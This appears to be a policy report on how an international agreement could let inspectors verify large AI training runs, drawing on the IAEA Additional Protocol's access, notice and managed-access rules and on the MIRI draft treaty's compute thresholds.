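# Access Terms for an Agreement to Inspect AI Training Runs

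## What a training-run inspection agreement is

A training-run inspection agreement is an arrangement between states that lets outside inspectors check how companies on their territory train advanced AI models. A training run is a computation that sets or changes a model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Each state would declare its facilities and planned runs. An inspectorate, either an international organisation or officials of the other state, would compare the declarations with what it found on site. As of December 2026 no such agreement exists. The nearest working precedent is in nuclear energy, where an agreement called the Additional Protocol lets the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit locations at short notice. This right is called complementary access.

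### How a developer makes a model

Pre-training comes first and usually takes longest. The developer starts with random parameters, feeds the model a very large body of text and other data, and has it predict what comes next. After each batch of predictions, the software measures the error and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Tens of thousands of specialised chips may repeat this step for months. The usual measure of a run's size is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, it takes. At intervals the system saves a checkpoint, a copy of the parameters, so that the developer can restart from there after a fault. Inspectors can use a series of checkpoints as a record of the run, but anyone who copies a late checkpoint has the developer's product, the model itself.

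Post-training is all later training of the same model. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good answers and applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring system rewards the attempts that succeed. This stage produces much of a model's skill at long tasks and much of its tendency to refuse harmful requests. It has no natural end, because a developer can post-train the same model many times.

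Next comes internal deployment, when staff begin to use the model inside the company. The company may later release the model, by giving customers access to it or letting anyone download its parameters, or may never release it. Staff test the model during internal deployment, but they also use it for ordinary work, including work on the next model. OpenAI, in *a blueprint for a federal framework*, reports early signs that AI is already accelerating AI development. If so, a model can have large effects before release, and inspectors who first arrived at release would miss them.

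### What inspectors would check

Inspectors confirm that a training run matches its declaration. They check that the site has as many chips as the state declared, that the run started and stopped on the stated dates, that the FLOP total is right, and that no undeclared run is sharing the hardware. They also confirm that the developer took whatever safety steps the parties had agreed. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on the website of a Tsinghua University research centre, suggests what a Chinese list of such steps might contain. Developers would test a model before release for its ability to write attack code, spread dangerous knowledge or deceive. Systems in use would keep tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and someone other than the developer would also hold those records.

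These tasks call for different evidence. Chip counts and power records can show how large a run was, but not whether the resulting model is safe. Testing the model cannot rule out a second run in the next hall. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of judging models by their behaviour, also distinguishes checks on the infrastructure around a model from evidence about the model itself, and treats the two as compatible. A drafter who wants both kinds of evidence has to write access terms for each.

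Developers could report all this themselves, and already report some of it. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, notes that the EU, the US and China all have initiatives with self-reporting requirements, but holds that self-reporting does not replace external oversight. The case for external oversight is stronger between rivals, because neither has much reason to trust the other's reports.

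Unlimited access also fails, because a developer's parameters and training methods are among its most valuable secrets, and the inspectors may work for the competitor that most wants them. The parties therefore have to bargain over how much inspectors see, and how useful each term is depends on the others. For example, a right to arrive on a few hours' notice helps little if the developer can keep inspectors away from the training logs, and full access to the logs is less useful if inspectors may come only after the run ends.

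Nuclear arms control offers no standard text to copy. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) separates two traditions that writers on AI tend to blend. The IAEA inspects a state's civilian nuclear programme to confirm that it stays civilian. In arms control, states verify each other's compliance under a protocol negotiated for each case. Verification may be extremely intrusive, as under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, or entirely remote, as with the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban. Inspection of training runs would not fit fully into either tradition, because the activity is mostly commercial, as in the IAEA's work, but the party relying on the findings is a rival power.

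Panda and McKeon expect the main obstacles to be political, as they were for nuclear weapons. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of verification and enforcement mechanisms, similarly says that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may become constraints before technical limits do. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) makes deliberately pessimistic assumptions and still finds that states could probably verify rules on AI development in data centres within a few years, given serious effort. One scheme it describes needs special-purpose verification hardware in data centres, plus a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data. Until someone builds these, verification will depend more on human inspectors, and so on the clauses that govern them.

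### Two kinds of agreement

A training-run inspection agreement can permit large training runs on condition that inspectors may monitor them, or it can ban runs above a certain size and inspect the smaller ones that remain legal. The first approach assumes that developers can accept constraints on frontier AI that outsiders can verify and independently audit. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) starts from the same premise.

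The access terms depend heavily on whether large training runs are legal or banned. Where they are legal, inspectors know which site to visit but need to find out what the developer is doing there. This requires deep access to a few sites over many months, probably continuing into post-training and internal deployment, and the model under inspection may be the developer's most valuable. Under a ban, the legal runs are small and their secrets are worth less, so a host gives up less by opening them to inspection. But inspectors must then verify that no large run is under way anywhere, including on chips that supposedly only serve existing models to customers. They need broad access for this, including knowledge of where the chips are, some way to tell what they are computing, and the right to visit undeclared sites.

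The most detailed public text of a banning agreement is the MIRI draft, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group in California, published in November 2025. It reworked an earlier text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A proceedings version, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026), followed in July 2026. Its drafters believe that AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. They want to halt progress towards such AI until development can proceed safely, while leaving today's applications in use.

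MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes two main bodies. An Executive Council, initially only the United States and China, sets policy and budgets by unanimous consent. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General tracks chips, monitors permitted training and updates the technical definitions. The earlier text relied on a much more centralised international authority. The November version leaves most verification to the leading members and their intelligence services, which seems closer to what the American or Chinese government might accept.

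Scher and colleagues believe the proposal would be technically sufficient if states adopted it now, but they concede that new training methods could weaken it and that the political will is missing. The text is useful even to a drafter of access terms who doesn't share its premise, because it gives specific numbers and procedures where most proposals stay general. However, its terms are designed to enforce a ban, and some of them would fit badly in an agreement that allows large runs.

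### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China are talking about AI, but there is no public record of them discussing inspections. They held a first AI dialogue during trade negotiations in September 2026, according to a Chinese commerce ministry statement reported in *Global Times*' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The White House fact sheet does not define an incident, as Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The two sides' public accounts also use different names for the subject. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and a joint decision to use that term, while *Urgent*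 (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout.

Both accounts put the next round in November. The AI result that US officials publicised that month came from Presidents Trump and Xi themselves, who met in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how that would work in practice. The two leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

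None of this gives either country a right to enter the other's data centres. MIRI outlines stages leading to its own agreement, and the incident channel resembles part of the second, in which the two countries open secure lines between officials and begin to notify each other of major training runs. Joint tests of verification methods come only after that. Official American statements also suggest little support for anything like an international inspectorate. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, welcomed the dialogue but said it must not "drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. That objection might not apply if the two countries inspected each other without creating a new organisation.

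In July 2026, however, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, a Washington think tank, has since recommended using the bilateral dialogue to prepare verification measures.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November, five days after the Shenzhen meeting, is the closest thing to a shared starting point. Its twelve Chinese and Western authors include Lu Chuanying, Wang Dong, Jeffrey Ding and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. They ask how governments can turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check, and they discuss three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Inspection visits fall most naturally under oversight. If the approaches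 are complementary, inspectors need not settle every question in person, and a cryptographic proof or a device in the data centre might replace some of the more intrusive access. Shih, Song and colleagues do not present any of this as ready for use. They write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and engagement with public authorities and industry. Their paper is evidence that experts from both countries can describe the problem in common terms, but it does not commit either government.

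### The reference run

To make notice periods, visits and costs easier to judge, this report uses a hypothetical training run, called the reference run, on 100,000 H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is a unit of computing capacity equal to one Nvidia H100 chip, which can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Pre-training lasts 120 days and post-training lasts 60. The developer then uses the model internally for 90 days before releasing it.

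Chips never reach their theoretical maximum for long, since they spend time waiting for data and for one another. The reference run assumes 40% utilisation, meaning that the chips deliver 40% of their maximum as useful training arithmetic. There are 10,368,000 seconds in 120 days, so pre-training comes to:

100,000 chips × (9.89 × 10^14) FLOP per second × 0.4 × 10,368,000 seconds ≈ 4.1 × 10^26 FLOP

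In chip-hours the sum is simpler: 100,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours = 288 million.

| Stage | Days | Chip-hours | FLOP at 40% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1–120 | 288 million | 4.1 × 10^26 |
| Post-training | 121–180 | up to 144 million | up to 2.1 × 10^26 |
| Internal use | 181–270 | depends on use | none, unless training resumes |

The post-training figures are upper bounds, because they assume that the developer keeps every chip on the task. An inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can calculate the chip-hours, but converting those to FLOP also requires knowing the utilisation, or how efficiently the chips ran. The same pre-training run would come to 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP at 30% utilisation and 5.1 × 10^26 at 50%. A developer could therefore understate a run by declaring too low a utilisation, even if it declared the number of chips correctly.

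The reference run is a plausible size for a large run but probably not the largest of 2026, since the figures available for comparison are old by the standards of the field. By one estimate that MIRI cites, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP as of 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The reference run is about 40 times that threshold. Meta reported in 2024 that it had trained its Llama 3.1 405B model with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP on up to 16,000 H100s, at a utilisation of 38 to 43%, which supports the 40% assumption. In the same year, xAI began operating a cluster of 100,000 H100s. There is less evidence for the lengths of the two later stages, which are round numbers, and a real developer may well overlap the stages.

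A site of this size would be hard to hide. *How to Catch a GPU* treats detection as possible at 10,000 H100-equivalents, a tenth of the reference cluster, though the figure rests on a single analysis and the paper does not examine active concealment closely. For the reference run, getting into the site is therefore likely to be harder than finding it.

The MIRI draft would make the run illegal, because it is about 400 times the largest size allowed. The same cluster, at the same utilisation, would reach that limit in about seven hours, so an inspectorate enforcing such a ban could not rely on sending a team the next day to catch a violation at a known site of this size.

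## Complementary access under the IAEA Additional Protocol

The Additional Protocol is a 1997 model text that a state adds to its safeguards agreement, the treaty under which the IAEA checks that the state's nuclear material stays in peaceful use. Complementary access lets inspectors visit places that routine inspections do not cover. An AI agreement would need a similar right for much the same reason: inspectors who see only what a party has declared are unlikely to find what it has left out.

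### Iraq and the limits of routine inspection

Under a standard safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count and measure it at agreed points inside declared facilities. Comparing the state's records with these measurements can show that the state has removed material from a declared store, but it shows little about material the state never declared. The IAEA could request a special inspection elsewhere, but it very rarely did.

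In August 1991 the IAEA's director general reported that Iraq had broken its safeguards agreement. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and Houck, 2010) dates the overhaul of the safeguards system from shortly after that report, but *Model Additional Protocol*, by the agency's own negotiator, Rockwood, traces the idea to before Iraq's violation was discovered. Inspectors had missed a secret weapons programme even though Iraq ran part of it at facilities they visited, in buildings next to the ones they were inspecting, according to the first volume of the *Review*. Inspectors at a data centre could easily miss an undeclared training run in the same way if they could verify the declared run in one hall but had no right to open the next.

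The IAEA's Board of Governors, a rotating group of member states, set up a drafting committee in June 1996. The IAEA recorded 61 states at the committee's first meetings, and the committee met 55 times, according to the Acronym Institute. The Board approved the result on 15 May 1997. *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes this speed to the fairly complete draft that the agency's staff, the Secretariat, presented. States still rewrote most of the access terms they cared about.

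### Where inspectors may go, and why

A state with a protocol first makes a much wider declaration. It describes every building on each nuclear site and lists uranium mines, factories that make certain equipment, and research on the nuclear fuel cycle that uses no nuclear material. It also gives general plans for the next ten years. Under Article 4, inspectors may not "mechanistically or systematically" try to verify all this. They need a permitted purpose for each visit, which depends on the kind of place. The table sets out the rules in Articles 4, 5 and 6, from the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026).

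| Location | Permitted purpose | Main activities | If the host cannot give access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any place on a declared nuclear site | Assure the absence of undeclared material and activities, on a selective basis | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, apply seals | No exception |
| Other declared places with nuclear material or ore, such as mines and waste stores | The same | Look around, count and measure material, take samples, read records of its quantity, origin and disposition | No exception |
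| Decommissioned facilities | Confirm that they remain decommissioned | As on a nuclear site | No exception |
| Declared places without nuclear material, such as research laboratories and equipment factories | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, read relevant production and shipping records | Every reasonable effort to satisfy the agency by other means |
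| Anywhere else the agency names | Resolve a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples; look around and use detectors only if the samples leave the matter open | Every reasonable effort at adjacent places or by other means |

*The IAEA Additional Protocol after the 2010 NPT Review* (2023), a paper from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), warns against describing complementary access as an unlimited right of inspection. The access in the last row comes closest, since the agency can name any location in the country, but once admitted, inspectors are at first allowed to do little more than take samples.

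The different purposes for access were the main compromise of the negotiation. The Secretariat's drafts put almost no limit on the reasons for access. Japan, Brazil and Egypt, later joined by Argentina, Belgium and Cuba, wanted visits only where the agency had a question or inconsistency to resolve. Australia, Greece, Sweden and others replied that inspectors had to be able to look around nuclear sites even when nothing in the declaration seemed wrong. The United States wanted largely unrestricted access at those sites and a way to deal with undeclared ones. The restrictive group eventually got its condition only for places without nuclear material. It also got the bar on mechanistic checking that Japan had proposed, which addressed many states' complaint that the agency carried out routine inspections by rote, without asking whether each one was useful.

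Drafters of an AI agreement have less reason to copy the Additional Protocol's bar on systematic verification. The IAEA must choose among a great many buildings in many countries, whereas an agreement that permits large training runs might cover a few dozen runs a year. Inspectors could check every run, and the parties may well prefer a fixed routine because it singles nobody out.

The host also has some control over what counts as a "site". Article 18 defines a site as the area that the state marks out in its design information, together with co-located installations that provide essential services. The problem would be worse for a data-centre campus, because a developer can spread one run over several buildings or rent part of a building to someone else. If the agreement lets the host set the boundary, a hall relevant to the inspection may fall outside it.

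### Private property and the "reasonable effort" rule

The exceptions in the table's last column came out of a dispute over national constitutions. Many of the places the Protocol opened to inspectors were private businesses outside the regulated nuclear industry, and Germany wanted the text to take account of constitutional limits on searches and seizures. Australia, supported by the United States and others, objected that a state cannot accept a treaty and then use its own law to avoid complying. Spain wanted a strict rule for installations under state control and a "best efforts" rule for the rest.

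The committee adopted a position close to Spain's. It rejected any constitutional exception for places with nuclear material. At other places, a host that is "unable" to give access must make "every reasonable effort" to satisfy the agency by other means. When "every reasonable effort" was also proposed for reports on private research, Mexico objected that the phrase was imprecise and might create loopholes. The chairman kept it on the understanding that it meant a very serious effort.

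By this logic, most AI developers would fall into the category with weaker access, because they are private companies and do not work under anything like nuclear licensing. An agreement modelled closely on Article 5 could therefore give inspectors a firm right to enter government facilities but only a qualified right to enter the places where most large training runs happen. The parties could avoid this by making access a condition of conducting a covered run, so that developers accept inspection in advance.

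### New techniques and physical traces

States also disagreed about which tools inspectors could add later. Algeria, Egypt, Argentina and Belgium were among those that wanted each new technique to require the host's consent. The United States wanted to leave the decision largely to the Secretariat, and Germany proposed approval by the Board. Under Article 6, the agency must show that a technique is technically feasible, obtain the Board's agreement and consult the host, but the host has no veto. The committee understood "agreed" to mean that the Board had reviewed the technique without objection. The agency needs the host's own agreement only at places the state has not declared, and there only for methods beyond sampling, observation and radiation detectors. A similar clause would be useful in an AI agreement because the methods for verifying training runs will probably change faster than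 the parties can amend a treaty.

The nuclear inspection tool that mattered most in practice was wiping surfaces and analysing the dust, which can hold particles of processed uranium long after the equipment has gone. In 2025 the head of the IAEA reminded the Board that inspectors had used complementary access to find man-made uranium particles at Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, three undeclared locations in Iran. This method has no obvious equivalent in computing, because a training run leaves no such residue in the building. Its traces are logs, checkpoints and power records, most of which the developer controls and can delete or alter.

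Iran's case also shows how easily a host can withdraw. Iran signed its protocol in 2003 and applied it provisionally, but never brought it into force. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Iran suspended the protocol in 2005. It resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021.

### Notice and the conduct of a visit

The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If inspectors are already at a nuclear site for a routine inspection or similar visit, they need give only two hours' notice to see another place on that site, or less in "exceptional circumstances". This shorter notice period directly addresses the problem found in Iraq, where undeclared work took place in buildings next to those being inspected. Older safeguards agreements already allow the IAEA to conduct a portion of its routine inspections without notice.

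The Secretariat had first proposed no notice for inspectors already on a site. Belgium, Japan, Germany and Egypt countered with 24 hours' notice everywhere. Algeria then asked for 36 hours, and Egypt and Syria for 48. One practical difficulty was that the officials accompanying the inspectors might not have access to a building that held no nuclear material. In January 1997 Germany proposed the two-tier rule, and Australia and Japan secured the two-hour norm with its exception. The Secretariat supported the German text with field trials in which inspectors already at a location had reached other places on the site within 15 minutes in 34 of 35 cases. The opponents of short notice thus accepted less than a full day's warning on nuclear sites, while the Secretariat kept unannounced access only for unusual cases. The committee never defined "exceptional" circumstances, and according to Rosenthal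 and colleagues, the agency alone decides which ones qualify.

The agency must give written notice stating the reasons for the visit and the planned activities. If it has a question or has found an inconsistency, it must let the host explain before it visits, unless it thinks the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. Either way, it may not draw a conclusion until the host has had a chance to explain. This is a sensible protection against false alarms for an AI agreement, because a schedule change or a restart after a hardware fault could look suspicious from outside. But asking for an explanation first also warns a host that has something to hide, so the exception is just as important.

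Visits take place during regular working hours unless the host agrees otherwise. This rule suits a laboratory better than a computing cluster, which runs day and night. A 40-hour working week would keep inspectors out for 128 of the week's 168 hours. The host may send escorts, provided they do not delay or impede the inspectors. Rosenthal and colleagues do not count working hours or escorts among the negotiation's twelve major issues, although the Netherlands worried that two hours' notice might be too short to arrange an escort.

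Under Article 10, the agency has 60 days after a visit to tell the host what it did. It must report its findings on any question or inconsistency within 30 days of establishing them, and it gives its overall conclusions once a year. These intervals are long for AI, since all of post-training in the reference run takes 60 days.

States can also accept short notice while keeping most of the country closed to inspectors. A proposed nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia would permit inspections on as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared nuclear sites, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps*. Inspectors could surprise the operators of those sites but could not follow a lead anywhere else.

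### Managed access

Managed access is the Protocol's main protection for secrets. Under Article 7, a host may request special arrangements at any location to prevent the spread of information that would help someone make nuclear weapons, to comply with rules on safety and physical security, or to guard trade secrets and other commercially sensitive information. The agency must then agree on arrangements with the host. These may not stop the agency from doing what is necessary to give credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared material or activities. Germany gave the simple example of a site map, which inspectors might need to consult without being free to take it away.

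States negotiated over the list of grounds. Germany at one point asked for a general exemption for classified information, and Australia asked for one covering national security. The Netherlands objected that a state could label anything as classified, and the United States warned against an approach that would put everything under managed access. Germany and Australia accepted narrower wording about physical protection and proliferation. Brazil wanted hosts to be able to restrict inspectors to resolving inconsistencies, but its proposal was not adopted.

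The host decides which information is commercially sensitive, and the agency decides which activities are necessary. The agency's right to decide this appears only in the negotiating record. Greece proposed writing it into Article 7, but the chairman declined because everyone already understood it that way. Two rival powers should probably not rely on such an understanding. The committee also did not explain how a host and the agency could agree on managed access arrangements within a two-hour notice period, although a host may say in its declaration where it expects to want them.

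An AI developer could cite commercial sensitivity alone to restrict access to nearly everything inspectors would want to see, including the model's parameters, the training code and the data. Managed access would then be the normal form of inspection, and the parties would have to work out most of the arrangements before the first visit.

### Who the inspectors are

A day's notice is workable only because states accept inspectors and issue their visas in advance. Under Article 11, the agency notifies a state that the Board has approved an official as an inspector, and the official is accepted unless the state objects within three months. The state may later ask the agency to withdraw an inspector. Article 12 gives the state one month to issue a visa, which must allow repeated entry and last at least a year.

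The IAEA notifies the host of a new inspector by registered mail, and the notice counts as received after seven days. The host then has three months to object and one month to issue a visa, so it could delay the inspector for about 128 days. That is longer than pre-training in the reference run, which takes 120 days. An AI inspectorate would therefore need a standing list of approved inspectors with valid visas before the first covered run began. If the two parties inspected each other, nationality would matter more than it does at the IAEA, because every inspector would work for the rival government.

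### Use since 1997

At the end of 2025, 144 states and Euratom (the European Atomic Energy Community) had an additional protocol in force. Another twelve states had signed one but not yet brought it into force. The IAEA's mid-2025 count was also 144, out of 191 states with any safeguards agreement.

Complementary access is nevertheless uncommon. The agency carried out 183 complementary accesses in 2018 and 140 in 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*. These were 6% and 5% of its field verifications in those years. In 2025 it made nearly 3,000 field verifications, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If the share has stayed about the same, the agency now carries out about 150 to 180 complementary accesses a year, or little more than one for each state with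 a protocol. Much of the right's value may come from deterrence, since a host cannot know which building the agency will ask to see.

Access does not quickly settle whether a state is hiding something. In 2007 the IAEA concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 47 of the 82 states that had both a protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement. In 2024 it reached the same conclusion for 75 of 137, so the share was a little over half in both years. In the remaining states, the IAEA had found no diversion but was still evaluating whether undeclared activities existed.

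The precedent is weakest for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most to an AI agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, and these five choose which parts of the Protocol to accept. In 1997 the United States offered to accept all of it, except for information and locations of direct national security significance. China and Russia made narrower offers that did not include complementary access. China's protocol entered into force in 2002 and the American one in 2009. A Chinese negotiator could fairly point out that the Protocol was designed mainly for other states.

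### How the right reaches an American company

An inspection treaty binds the state, but someone else usually owns the building being inspected. The United States signed its protocol in June 1998 and then needed the Senate's consent and a new statute. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee recommended consent with two conditions and eight understandings, and the Senate consented in March 2004. Congress passed the implementing law, the United States Additional Protocol Implementation Act, in 2006.

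Under the Act, the government must give written notice to the owner, operator, occupant or agent in charge of a location as soon as possible after the IAEA asks for access. The notice includes the purpose of the visit, the reason for choosing that location, the planned activities and the inspectors' names. Officials then ask for consent. If the company refuses, officials can apply to a judge for an administrative search warrant. Where the Protocol allows two hours' notice or less, they may enter without consent or a warrant, but only to the extent permitted by the Fourth Amendment, which bars unreasonable searches. For private firms that the nuclear regulator does not license, Commerce Department regulations set the detailed procedure, and a government team accompanies the inspectors.

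That short-notice route might be harder to use against an AI developer. Rosenthal and colleagues note that in most countries the expectation of privacy diminishes as state regulation increases. A lightly regulated AI company therefore has a better argument than the operator of a licensed nuclear plant that officials need a warrant, and the time taken to get one would count against the notice period.

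The Act also closes several kinds of data to inspectors unless the Protocol requires access to them:

- financial data, other than production data
- sales and marketing data, other than shipment data
- pricing data
- personnel data
- patent data
- records kept for environmental or workplace safety rules
- research data

Inspectors at a uranium facility can do most of their work without research or personnel data, which the US law implementing the protocol puts off limits. At an AI company, research data could include the training logs and experimental results that show what a run was for, and personnel data could show who worked on it. An AI agreement would have to name the records inspectors need, because a similar statute would otherwise bar access to them. The US law also bars employees of the federal environmental, mine safety and workplace safety agencies from taking part in the visit,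 so private owners need not fear that it will turn into a general regulatory inspection. An AI agreement could adopt this rule directly.

The national security exclusion is harder to transfer to an AI agreement. The American protocol does not apply where it would give the IAEA access to activities of direct national security significance, or to locations and information associated with them. It is possible to separate these activities from civilian nuclear work because the two often take place at different sites. Large AI models are general-purpose, and a developer may train one model for both commercial customers and a defence ministry. If an AI agreement had the same exclusion, a government could exempt a training run from inspection by giving the developer a defence contract.

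### What the Protocol leaves out

The Protocol does not give inspectors a permanent presence at a site. Article 4 sets no maximum length for a visit, but each visit requires separate notice and reasons. Between visits, the agency relies on other means, such as the cameras and seals it installs under its safeguards agreements. This is adequate for material that stays in place, but less so for a training run, which can change from one day to the next.

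The Protocol also gives inspectors no express right to interview anyone. Article 6 allows them to look, sample, measure and read certain records. The agency can ask the state to clarify its declaration, and inspectors do ask for explanations on site, but the Protocol does not oblige employees to answer. For AI this may be the most serious omission, because an engineer can often explain in a few minutes what an inspector would struggle to reconstruct from the logs.

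The Protocol also has no cost clause of its own. Article 1 carries over the provisions of the underlying safeguards agreement wherever they are compatible, including the rule on expenses and the procedures for arbitration and for reporting non-compliance to the UN Security Council. An AI agreement would have no underlying agreement to draw on, so its drafters would have to write all of these provisions themselves.

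## Which training runs and post-training stages are covered

The scope clause has to define what makes a training run covered and when coverage ends. The Additional Protocol applies inspection rights mainly to places and materials, but an AI agreement has to apply them to an activity. It is unclear where training starts and ends, because developers build one run on the results of another and keep adjusting models that customers already use.

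### Choosing a trigger

FLOP is the usual choice because a developer can calculate the total before the run starts. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model processes. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP.

That total has become a weaker guide to what a model can do. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to the research group Epoch AI, because it concentrated on post-training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, so a trigger at that level would have missed them. Outsiders also struggle to check the figure. Where a company publishes too little, Epoch AI estimates a language model's training compute from its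 benchmark scores, so the estimate can't then be used to predict the model's capability.

Inspectors can count chips more easily. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. But inspectors can learn little from the number of chips at a site alone. Lee (2025) calculated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that one site could complete that many runs in a month. Scher and Thiergart also warn that a developer can split a single run among several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each.

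Measured capability is closest to what the parties care about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit training on that basis, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it. A capability trigger therefore can't be used to require advance declaration, though it can bring a model under the agreement if the model turns out to be more capable than expected from its compute.

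A spending limit is easy to audit but quickly goes out of date. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. A developer that received free computing time from its government could also stay under any spending limit.

For an agreement that permits large runs, the best trigger is probably FLOP or chip-hours, whichever comes first, with capability as a backstop:

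> A training run is covered if it has used, or the developer expects it to use, at least 10^25 FLOP or 7 million H100-equivalent-hours, whether at one site or several. A model that reaches the agreed score on an agreed test is covered regardless of its training compute.

The limits of 10^25 FLOP and 7 million chip-hours are equivalent at 40% utilisation, and the reference cluster would reach them in about three days. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently, so it would reach the chip-hour limit first. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume utilisation of 5 to 20% for that stage. At 10%, 7 million chip-hours yield only 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a quarter of the FLOP limit.

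Chip-hours have a weakness too, because an H100-equivalent measures only arithmetic. Epoch AI estimates that in the year to mid-2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model, so newer chips may do more reinforcement learning per H100-equivalent-hour. The likely sign that the trigger has failed is a strong model on the market that matches no declaration.

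### The MIRI draft's definitions and thresholds

MIRI's draft defines a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters. This includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and large searches for the best training settings, if they update parameters. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training, so a developer can't resume pre-training an old model and claim the higher limit for new models. The draft counts FLOP as 16-bit equivalents or as operations in the format used, whichever is higher, so switching to less precise arithmetic doesn't lower the total.

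| Threshold | FLOP | Effect | Time for the reference cluster to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Threshold | 10^24 | Ban on any larger training run | 7 hours |
| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10^23 | Ban on any larger post-training run | 42 minutes |
| Monitored Threshold | 10^22 | Advance report, approval and monitoring | 4 minutes |

Scher and colleagues set the 10^24 FLOP limit cautiously because nobody knows how much training compute would produce a dangerous model, and they consider a limit that is too high far worse than one that is too low. The limit is slightly below the compute of models that were near the state of the art in August 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The margin allows for improvements in algorithms and data, which make later models more capable for the same compute.

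The 10^23 limit deals with models that already exist. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download the parameters of many of them. States cannot realistically stop people from using those models, but they can prevent large modifications.

Monitoring starts at 10^22 FLOP because models trained with that much compute have so far appeared harmless and hobbyists would not reach it by accident. The draft gives a time of about a week for such a run on 16 H100s, which is right only if the chips run at their full rated 16-bit speed. At 40% utilisation, the run would take 18 days.

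All three thresholds are far below the compute used for frontier training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the Strict Threshold. A threshold of 10^22 FLOP would require approval for even modest experiments at a leading developer. The earlier wording on the If Anyone Builds It website has the same thresholds.

The draft also has two gaps that any drafter should close. First, Articles II and IV have no rule for adding successive runs together, so a developer could argue that ten post-training runs of 9 × 10^22 FLOP on one old model were all legal, although together they used nine times the limit. Second, the article applies the 10^23 limit to all post-training, but the drafters explain it in their notes as a rule for models that predate the agreement. Under the article's wording, a new model could stay below 10^24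 FLOP in total and still break the post-training limit.

A fixed threshold also covers more developers each year. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer at a tenth of the threshold would pass it in about 17 months. Raising the threshold would save inspectors' time, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they achieve the same capability with less compute. The MIRI draft lets the Director-General change a threshold immediately in an urgent case, and the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it. An agreement that permits large runs could use the same procedure alongside a yearly review.

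### Why post-training has to be covered

Available figures for post-training's share of compute range from under a tenth to more than half. Companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute, and Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on scaling reinforcement learning.

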